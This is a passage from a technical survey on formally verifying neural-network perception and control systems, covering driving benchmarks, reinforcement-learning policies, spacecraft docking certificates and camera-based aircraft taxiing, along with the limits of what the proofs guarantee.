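The traffic sign benchmark tests local robustness directly. Its three networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and sort photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They are binarised rather than rectifier networks, which means their weights or unit outputs are restricted to −1 and +1 to save memory and energy. For each network, the benchmark uses three randomly chosen images and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

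No verifier proved any of the 45 queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the next best verifier, Vibecheck, found them for 22. These networks are fragile, even though two of them classify more than 95 percent of the German test images correctly.

The same two networks correctly classified only 82 to 84 percent of Chinese signs from classes that the two countries share. A proof of local robustness around a German sign would give no information about this drop, because a foreign sign differs in design and usually in background and lighting.

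Object detection is harder to specify because the network has to find objects as well as name them. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a simplified version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller core network. The network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, divides each into 169 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. Each box has a position, a confidence score and scores for the possible types of object. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the original object with enough confidence.

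α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 queries, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved it for 64. The network's training helps to explain the difference from the traffic signs, since its developers trained it on adversarial examples. But the property is also weak. It allows any number of extra boxes, so a detector could pass while reporting obstacles on an empty road, which might make a car brake hard for nothing. It also concerns one frame at a time, whereas a car has to follow an object across many frames.

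### Moving the camera

When a camera on a car shakes or turns, many pixels change at once in a coordinated way. The MetaRoom benchmark covers such movements, although it was built for indoor robots. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene to calculate how the image changes as the camera moves. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and sort images of indoor objects into 20 classes.

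Verifiers settled 99 of the 100 queries in this benchmark, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. But the movements are tiny. The benchmark's description gives 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A car at 20 miles per hour covers that distance in about a millionth of a second, and turning the camera by that angle shifts its aim by about a fifth of a millimetre at 50 metres.

The benchmark may use such small movements partly because of how it encodes them for the verifier. The camera's position is a single number, but the query specifies only the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches during the movement, and lets all 5,376 values vary independently within those limits. The resulting set contains every real view, so a proof is valid, but it also contains a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce. A larger movement would quickly widen the set until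 the proof failed on these impossible images.

### Generating the images from a few numbers

Another way to exclude impossible images is to generate the input images with a neural network. In the competition's vehicle-ahead benchmark, a generator network receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the corresponding camera image. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. Each query allows a small range of distances and surroundings, and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly larger range around the same centre.

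The property here is a physical one, that the network's estimate of the distance to a vehicle must be close to the actual distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and use images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving the property for eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

The generator is also the weak point. A proof covers only the images it can draw, and four numbers cannot describe everything that might appear on a road. A counterexample is ambiguous too, since either the second network misjudged the distance or the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place. To turn such a proof into a claim about a real car, someone would have to show that the generator's images include the real ones, or come close enough. That is again a question about which pixel arrays show what. (Researchers have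 used the same technique for aircraft that steer along a taxiway by camera.)

Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measures how often the perception network errs instead of seeking certainty about it. The method divides a task into scenarios with different environmental conditions. For each scenario, it replaces the network with a small probabilistic model based on the network's performance on data from those conditions. A verifier can then bound the probability that the whole system fails, however the conditions change during the task. One of the two case studies is a simulated F1Tenth, a small autonomous car that senses its surroundings with a laser. The bound is useful because it covers the whole system, but it is only as reliable as the data for each scenario.

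### Fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues verified steering networks against weather and darkness in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained two networks for each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. One learned from clear images only, and the other from clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each controls only the steering, while the car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour.

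At many points along the route, the simulator rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. The verifier then considered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

The image is clear at s = 0, and the fog is at full strength at s = 1. Thousands of pixels change, but s is the only variable, so the set contains far fewer impossible images than one that lets each pixel vary separately.

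The limit on the steering comes from the size of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δ (in radians), then after T seconds the car has moved sideways by about

y = v²T²Δ / (2L),

where v is its speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between its axles. Ghalan and colleagues set T, the time for which an error persists, to 1.85 seconds, based on which highway laps left the lane. An error of 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole 0.668 metres.

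They bounded the steering with CROWN, a relaxation method that replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. They split the range of s into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight, then averaged the steering changes over the whole lap. On the arterial, the calculation covers 133 camera positions, each with its own fog strength, and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Exhaustive testing with only ten strengths per position would require checking 10¹³³ combinations.

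The table compares the simulated laps with the verifier's results. "Within limit" means the verifier proved that the average steering change is below 0.84 degrees.

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane; within limit | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane; within limit | stayed in lane; within limit | stayed in lane; within limit |
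| Arterial, clear only | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane; not proved | stayed in lane; not proved | stayed in lane; within limit |

The verifier and the simulator agree in 10 of 12 cases, and no network that passed the verifier left its lane. They agree in four of the six cases on the arterial, which is the fairer test because the researchers had fitted T to the highway. In the other two, the verifier was right by its own criterion to reject the network, because it found patterns of fog or darkness that push the average beyond the limit. The strength of these patterns varies from place to place along the road. The simulator applies the same strength everywhere, so the laps never tested them.

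For the arterial network trained only on clear images, full-strength fog changed the average steering by 0.69 times the limit, and full-strength low sun changed it by 0.37 times. At intermediate strengths these figures rose to 1.01 and 1.87, so a check at full strength alone would have passed a network that the wider check rejects. Ghalan and colleagues say this explains why the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The explanation seems incomplete, since those laps were driven at full strength, where the change in average steering was within the limit. The researchers plan to test the network's driving at intermediate strengths.

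"Within limit" is also weaker than a proof that the car stays in its lane. The average covers the whole lap, so a large error on one bend may barely raise it. The researchers first tried using the worst single image, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly. The calculation also measures only the change from the network's steering in clear conditions, which may already be off centre. In the one arterial case that passed, the car strayed 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane, exactly the distance available. Some of the blended images may never occur on a road, because an equal blend of a clear and a night-time image is not a picture of dusk. The method could not handle rain because the simulator draws it with a random element, which two fixed images cannot capture.

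### Keeping a safe distance

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Its inputs can be as simple as a distance and a speed, so engineers can state the safety property exactly. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses it as the main example. The vehicle in front drives at constant speed, and a network chooses the following car's acceleration from the gap and the relative speed. The gap must always stay above zero. Cruise control should be safe however long the trip lasts, so a proof covering only the next few seconds would not be enough.

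Suppose the gap is shrinking at w metres per second and full braking reduces w by B metres per second each second. The car then needs w²/(2B) metres to stop closing in. If it keeps its speed for another T seconds before it can brake, it needs a further wT metres. The network must therefore choose to hold speed only when the gap is larger than w²/(2B) + wT. With w = 10, B = 5 and T = 0.1, that is 10 + 1 = 11 metres.

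Teuber and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a proof for unlimited time:

1. Describe a broad set of permitted decisions, for example that the car may always brake fully but may hold its speed only when the gap is large enough.
2. Prove, with a logic designed for physical motion, that a car following these rules never crashes, however long it drives.
3. Derive from the rules a condition on a single decision: which accelerations are permitted for a given gap and relative speed.
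4. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's choice always meets this condition.

The verifier only has to examine one run of the network to prove a closed-loop property. Every permitted decision leaves the car where another safe decision is possible, so the argument can repeat indefinitely. This avoids the long chain of network copies that made whole encounters so hard to verify for ACAS Xu. However, someone must first find suitable rules, and the condition contains squares such as w², which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues built a tool for ReLU networks that approximates such terms and uses exact reasoning when the approximation is too coarse to decide.

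The competition added a cruise control benchmark in 2026, with one network and 50 queries. The benchmark uses the new version of the query language, which allows nonlinear conditions. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so their results conflict with α,β-CROWN's on at least one query.

A proof about a cruise control system assumes that the measured gap and speed are correct. If a camera and a second network supply those measurements, the proof doesn't cover how they are derived from the images, because nobody can specify what that step should do.

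### What the proofs are worth on the road

Katz and colleagues argue that local robustness matters for vehicles because attackers can create adversarial examples in the physical world, and because small changes to untested inputs should not drastically change a network's output. Failed proofs are useful too, since a developer who learned that 36 of 45 queries on a sign classifier produced counterexamples would have good reason not to deploy it.

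Ghalan and colleagues object to the sets of images that verifiers usually examine. Researchers tend to choose how much the pixels may change based on what a verifier can handle. A set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could form, so a bound covering the whole set reveals little about real driving.

For ordinary driving, the objection is the stronger argument. Sunshine and new banners threw PilotNet off course in Las Vegas, and such changes lie far outside any set of small pixel changes. Proofs of local robustness are more relevant to deliberate attacks, but they don't cover all of them. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof that assumes a small limit on the change to each pixel does not cover it.

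Safety standards for cars approach the problem from another direction. Ghalan and colleagues discuss four:

- ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It assigns safety requirements to components whose ways of failing engineers can list, and it needs adapting before it can cover machine learning.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera system that works as designed but misreads a scene.
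- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components.
- UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole.

On their account, all four assume that engineers can list what might go wrong, and the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to treat this way. In practice, companies repeatedly test and fix what they find, doing much of the testing in simulation. They then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The robotaxi company Waymo has published its approach to building one.

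Ghalan and colleagues propose formal proof as one part of a safety case, alongside simulation. They do not present it as a requirement of these standards, and they write that the car industry has barely begun to adopt it.

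## Controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning

The ACAS Xu networks learned by copying a table, and Nvidia's steering network by copying human drivers. Deep reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. A network, known as a policy, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that is higher when things go well. Over many trials, training adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of

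r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Papers on verifying policies often cite successes in games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a network to play Atari video games from the screen image, and in 2016 David Silver and colleagues published AlphaGo, which beat a professional player at Go. Mistakes in these games did no harm because the program could start another game, but a controller's mistake can crash a robot or a spacecraft. Training doesn't rule out such mistakes, because it only raises the average reward, and a policy can earn a high average while failing badly in states it rarely met.

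### Why sequences are harder than single decisions

A policy's actions affect the states it encounters next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still lead to an accident, because small errors add up over a long run.

Checking a controller over k steps requires chaining k copies of its network, linked by a model of the environment, as with a whole ACAS Xu encounter. A network with n ReLUs therefore produces a query with k × n ReLUs. For example, a spacecraft controller with 40 ReLUs that needs 50 steps to dock produces a query with 2,000. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a closed-loop system settles at its target is NP-hard in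 general, even when the network has a single neuron.

Most closed-loop properties are either safety or liveness properties. A safety property requires that the system never reaches a bad state, such as a collision, and a liveness property requires that it eventually reaches a good one, such as its destination. A finite run that ends in a bad state disproves a safety property, but no finite run can disprove a liveness property, because the good state might still come later.

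### Bounded checking, k-induction and invariants

Suppose a tank keeps half its water from one step to the next, and a network with one ReLU decides how much water a pump adds. If the level is x, the next level is

x′ = x/2 + ReLU(6 − 2x).

The level starts between 2 and 4, and it must never exceed 5.

Bounded model checking searches for a bad state within k steps of the start. The level lies between 1.5 and 3 after one step and between 1.5 and 3.75 after two, so the tank doesn't overflow within two steps. But however large k is, checking k steps doesn't rule out an overflow at step k + 1.

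k-induction checks whether any k consecutive acceptable states can lead to a bad one, regardless of where the system starts. For k = 1, this check fails here because a level of 0.5 is acceptable but the next level is 0.25 + 5 = 5.25, which is an overflow. This doesn't show a real fault, since the tank may never get down to 0.5. For k = 2, the check succeeds. The tank can overflow only from a level below 2/3, but the level after any step is at least 1.5, so two consecutive acceptable levels can't lead to an overflow. The starting level and the level after one step are both acceptable, so the tank never overflows.

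An invariant is a set of states that the system can never leave and that contains every starting state and no bad ones. The levels from 1.5 to 4 form an invariant for the tank, because from any of them the next level is between 1.5 and 3.75. Checking this takes only one copy of the network. Finding an invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

Liveness can be proved in a similar way. Suppose the level x must keep returning to 2 or more. If x is below 2, the next level is 6 − 1.5x, which is more than 3. The level therefore can't be below 2 twice in a row, so the property always holds.

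### Internet traffic and video streaming

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied these methods to real policies in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded checks and k-induction, and increases k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time. The earlier whiRL 1.0 used only bounded checks, so it could find violations but rarely prove that a property held over a long run. The researchers chose computer networking because its policies are fairly small and each input has a clear meaning.

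Aurora, one of these policies, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics about delays and losses for each of its last ten decisions. It has 48 ReLUs and one output, which is positive to speed up and negative to slow down. Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video. DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

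| Policy | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | While conditions stay excellent, it eventually speeds up | proved with k = 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | While conditions stay poor, it eventually slows down | proved with k = 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it never slows down | counterexample | – |
| Pensieve | After fast downloads, it raises the resolution before the video ends | counterexample | – |
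| Pensieve | After slow downloads, it lowers the resolution before the video ends | proved with k = 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With identical jobs waiting, it prefers starting job 2 to waiting | proved | seconds |

The two Aurora proofs show that the policy responds within a fixed number of decisions, not just eventually. One shows that it speeds up at least once in any two consecutive decisions, and the other that it slows down at least once in any five. Longer sequences took longer to verify, with the time rising from seconds to hours as the number of ReLUs rose from 96 to 240.

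Aurora's input covers its last ten decisions, so two consecutive inputs share nine of them. Amir and colleagues added this overlap to the query as a constraint, which leaves the solver far fewer combinations to search than if the copies of the network were independent.

These proofs need almost no model of the internet. They assume only that the statistics stay within a range that counts as excellent or poor, and let them vary freely inside it, so they cover only periods when conditions stay in that range. The Pensieve proof also assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

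The DeepRM result proves that the policy has a fault: it prefers starting job 2 to waiting however busy the machines are, even when no processor or memory is free. whiRL 1.0 had previously found only individual cases of this.

Amir and colleagues also trained several new copies of Aurora. The copies all earned about the same reward but differed in when they wrongly failed to slow down. For some, the failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest congestion readings, and for others, on the size of the readings.

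### Choosing among 780 robot policies

If equally successful policies can fail in different ways, a verifier can help choose between them. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* with the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The policy's nine inputs are the distance and direction of the target and the readings from seven laser sensors spaced 30 degrees apart. The network has two layers of 16 ReLUs and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right.

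The team trained 260 policies with each of three standard algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the value of each action, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO combines the two approaches while limiting how much each update changes the policy. All 780 policies reached the target in at least 96 percent of attempts during training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one over another.

The researchers then checked six properties. Three concern a single decision and require that the robot not drive into an obstacle straight ahead, or slightly to the left or right, when it could turn away. The other three concern endless turning on the spot. A robot that turns left and then right is back where it started, and because the policy always reacts to the same readings in the same way, it will repeat these turns for ever. The same happens after twelve 30-degree turns in one direction.

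The turning angle and the sensor spacing were deliberately matched. After a 30-degree turn, six of the seven readings shift by one sensor, so the query can link one step to the next without a map.

The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm had a counterexample.

| Fault | Steps | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits an obstacle straight ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
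| Hits an obstacle ahead to the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Hits an obstacle ahead to the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates left and right for ever | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left for ever | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circles right for ever | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Only two of the 780 policies, both trained with PPO, avoided all six faults. The figures for circling are minimums because more than a quarter of the circling queries hit the 12-hour time limit. Each of these queries chains 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total.

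A policy that succeeds 96 percent of the time can still fail this many checks because the verifier covers every combination of sensor readings that leaves the robot a way out, while training covers only the situations that came up in the simulated arena. As with the ACAS Xu collisions, the counterexamples don't show how common the failures are. But the team reproduced faulty behaviour on a physical robot, so the counterexamples are not just artefacts of the query.

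A cheaper search that follows the network's gradient found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision faults, missing a third of them.

Proofs also have an advantage over tests when a team is choosing among many policies. A team that tests 780 policies and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was lucky in the tests, so its score overstates its quality. A proof about the chosen policy holds no matter how many others the team discarded.

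A policy can pass all six checks and still be poor, since a robot that stays far from every obstacle may never reach a target beside one. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how close an obstacle straight ahead could be while each policy would still move the robot forward. One of the two policies that passed needed twice as much room as the other.

Proofs don't carry over to later versions of a policy either. The team saved each policy at five stages of training and found 21 cases with DDQN in which further training had undone a circling property that an earlier version satisfied. There were ten such cases with Reinforce and one with PPO.

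### Proving that a spacecraft docks safely

Chaining copies of the network doesn't work for tasks that take many steps. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. In their task, a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to dock with another one in two dimensions, using thrusters with a force of up to one newton in each direction. The state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. The speed limit, in metres per second, falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

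speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres.

The policies easily learned to dock but had difficulty learning to obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs, a policy with two layers of 16 ReLUs always docked but obeyed the speed limit only 30 percent of the time. The figure was 5 percent with 32 ReLUs per layer and 100 percent with 64. Docking took about 50 steps or more, often along a spiral path that also made k-induction difficult.

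The researchers instead trained a second network, V, as a certificate. It assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions, for some thresholds β < α and some ε > 0:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. Whenever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not yet docked, V falls by at least ε in the next step.
3. V is at least α in every unsafe state.

Together, these conditions imply safety and liveness. V starts at or below β and can only fall, so it never reaches α, and the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't keep falling by ε for ever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. Control theorists would call V both a Lyapunov function, because it keeps falling towards a goal, and a barrier function, because it separates safe from unsafe states.

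All three conditions are easier to check because they concern at most one step. Checking the second condition takes one copy of the controller, with 40 ReLUs, and two copies of the certificate, with 60 each. The total is 160 ReLUs, compared with the 2,000 needed to follow a whole docking manoeuvre. The cruise control proof by Teuber and colleagues, described earlier, also covered unlimited time by checking a single decision, but it relied on rules that people had to find. The certificate used here is produced by training, and the verifier only has to check it.

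The controller and certificate go through a repeated cycle:

1. Train both networks until they satisfy the conditions on all the training examples.
2. Search for counterexamples with a complete verifier.
3. If there are any, add states close to them to the training examples and start again.

This basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for the smallest set of starting positions. Two changes helped. The researchers fixed the value of V in advance for docked and unsafe states, so that the network had less to learn. They also built the proof in stages. The first controller handles starting positions close to the target, and each later controller only has to bring the spacecraft from further away into the region where the previous certificate applies. With five stages, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the target along each axis, and the fastest run took 5.7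 hours.

The proof guarantees docking, but not that it will happen quickly. The researchers set ε to 10⁻⁷ and β to 1, so the conditions would allow ten million steps if V could not fall below zero. The speed limit applies only at the end of each step.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Marzari and colleagues survey verification methods for learned policies and list only three that analyse more than one step. Tools for verifying single decisions are much more mature, partly because developers can use ordinary network verifiers without modelling the environment. The survey also finds no standard set of multi-step benchmarks for learned policies.

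The ARCH workshop on verifying physical systems holds an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round, in which four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks. The report describes reinforcement learning only for the docking and navigation controllers. Most of the others learned by imitating conventional controllers.

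The tools start with a set of possible states and compute a simple set that contains every output the network could produce from them. They use this to compute a set containing every state the system could reach by the next decision, then repeat the process. The method is sound, but each step adds some states that the real system can't reach, and these can accumulate until the set is too large for the tools to prove anything.

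| Benchmark | State variables | Seconds covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | proved for slow descents, counterexamples for fast ones |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 | proved for all three controllers |
| Car-like unicycle | 4 | 10 | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 | proved for one controller, counterexample for the other |
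| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 | proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsolved; proved only for lower starting speeds |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | proved |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 | proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | counterexample |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | proved |

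These systems are small, with no controller having more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. No proof for a benchmark's full starting set covers more than 20 seconds. Progress has been slow. The organisers used the same benchmarks in 2025, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

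The competition's docking benchmark is unsolved, although Mandal and colleagues proved a docking controller safe two years earlier. Both problems have the same equations of motion and speed limit, but the competition's controller has two layers of 256 smooth units, and its spacecraft starts much further away, between 70 and 106 metres from the target along each axis. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the competition's only nonlinear safety condition.

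The starting speeds probably make this worse. They go up to 0.28 metres per second along each axis, or 0.396 overall, while the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. The margin is less than 2 percent, so a small overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did succeed when its developers halved the starting speeds.

Mandal and colleagues could also retrain their controller whenever a proof failed, while the competition's tools must verify the controller as given. The navigation benchmark shows the effect of training with two controllers of the same size, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states at a time to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A developer who plans for verification from the start therefore has a much better chance of getting a proof.

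### When the model of the environment is wrong

A closed-loop proof is about the equations that model a machine, and the real machine may not follow them. The docking equations, for instance, are a first-order approximation of how two spacecraft move relative to each other. Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration* that docking methods based on predefined models often cope poorly with realistic conditions in orbit. Their own controller learns from expert demonstrations without a model, but a closed-loop proof needs one. In the certificate methods that Abate (2025) describes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, training uses only samples of a system's behaviour, while the final check relies on full knowledge of the model.

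A small modelling choice can reverse a verification result. In the ARCH competition, the single pendulum's controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the specification. The tool immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

Simulation has the same weakness, since a simulator is also a model. A proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so engineers can test them separately, including on hardware. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) mentions a learned controller whose developers tested its close-range manoeuvres on an air-bearing platform, where a vehicle glides on a thin film of air with almost no friction.

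Engineers can also build uncertainty into the model. Suppose the tank keeps between 40 and 60 percent of its water at each step, and the share can change from step to step. The level then stays between 1.2 and 4.32, and the proof still holds. If the share can vary between 20 and 80 percent, the tank can overflow. From a level of 3, it can drop to 0.6 and then jump to 0.48 + 4.8 = 5.28. Allowing for more uncertainty makes a proof more relevant but harder to obtain, and sometimes makes the property false.

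The unicycle benchmark includes a small unknown disturbance, but JuliaReach treats it as constant throughout the run, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that varies over time.

A third option is to keep checking while the system runs. Marzari and colleagues describe certificates that replace a policy's action when it would be unsafe. A monitor can also compare each new state with the model's prediction and switch to a simpler controller if the two differ too much. Both methods work only if a safe alternative is available. Braking can be that alternative for a cruise controller but not for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

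When faults are random, a bound on the probability of failure may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) compute such bounds for a pendulum and a pole on a cart, assuming that each action has a 20 percent chance of happening twice. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the possible states into boxes and splits each box until the policy chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then calculates the highest probability of failure from each starting box.

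For some starting states of the pendulum, the bound was zero, so no combination of these faults could cause a failure within the seven steps that the calculation covered. Seven steps last only 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the cart task, and the calculation took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. Bacci and Parker also assume that the equations of motion are known exactly, so their bounds account for faulty actuators but not for errors in those equations.

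*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) addresses that gap more directly. It combines k-induction with barrier certificates and replaces the hand-written equations with a representation calculated from recorded data. The proof then depends on whether the recordings, and the functions chosen to represent them, capture how the system behaves.

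## Taxiing by camera and predicting component life: what aviation certification asks for

A closed-loop proof needs a model of how the machine moves. If the controller steers by camera, the proof also needs a model of what the camera sees from each position. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter in the real world. Researchers currently use a second neural network to generate the images instead, as in the competition's vehicle-ahead benchmark. That benchmark checks single distance estimates, but aviation researchers had already used the idea to prove a property of an aircraft's whole path.

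### A runway in 128 pixels

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The aircraft, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing, taxis at 5 metres per second. The images come from a flight simulator and reach the controller as only 8 by 16 grey pixels.

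From these 128 brightness values, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with angles in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards it.

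The team wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and that it ends up near the middle. Both properties are easy to state in terms of p and θ, but not in terms of pixels.

The number of inputs is also a problem, because the team's method examines the input space cell by cell, much like Bak and Tran's grid for ACAS Xu. Dividing p and θ into 128 ranges each gives 16,384 cells, but dividing each of the 128 pixels into two ranges would give about 3×10³⁸.

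### Replacing the camera with a generator

The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones.

In this case the generator receives four numbers: the state variables p and θ, and two latent variables, which have no fixed meaning and account for whatever else changes the picture. The team intended the latent variables to capture the aircraft's progress along the runway, which determines whether the camera sees a centreline dash or the gap between dashes. The training data consisted of 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

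The first generator was a type of convolutional network that most verifiers could not handle, so the team trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy its images. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it produced only the gaps between dashes. This failure is common because a generator can fool the discriminator with a narrow range of convincing images.

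The researchers then fed the generator's output straight into the controller. The combined network has four inputs, and the 128 pixels become one more layer inside it. The proof proceeds as follows:

1. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller could choose, over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.
2. The equations of motion turn this range into a set of cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
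3. To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the method marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as a failure. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are safe.
4. To check that the aircraft approaches the centreline, the method starts from a set of cells and follows all their successors until the set stops changing.

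The second step overestimates where the aircraft can go. In one cell, for example, p lies between 2.00 and 2.17 metres and θ between 3 and 3.5 degrees. In a one-second time step, the aircraft moves sideways by 5·sin θ metres, so its new position lies between 2.26 and 2.48 metres. The method counts the whole of every cell that overlaps this range, including parts the aircraft can't reach, but it remains sound, as with the ARCH tools.

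Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The method could not settle cases where the aircraft starts near an edge, pointing away from the centreline, and probably has no time to turn. For heading errors below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely, because the region is invariant.

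### What the generator leaves out

As with the vehicle-ahead benchmark, the guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce, here for the aircraft's true state. A short sequence of images outside this set could cause an accident. At a heading error of 30 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second and goes from the centreline to the edge in four seconds.

To measure how much the generator misses, the team used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that every pixel is off by about 9 percent of the brightness range. For the generator they used, the worst match showed the edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

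This measure is useful for comparing generators, and it clearly revealed the one that drew only gaps. But the proof still doesn't cover a training image at any distance above zero from the generated images, even if it looks almost the same as one of them to a person. One remedy would be to verify every image within some distance of a generated one, which Katz, Corso and colleagues left to future work. That would bring the 128 separate pixel values back into the query.

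This gap matters in practice. The team that trained the controller had earlier found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The new proof doesn't rule out such failures because the generator doesn't produce noisy images.

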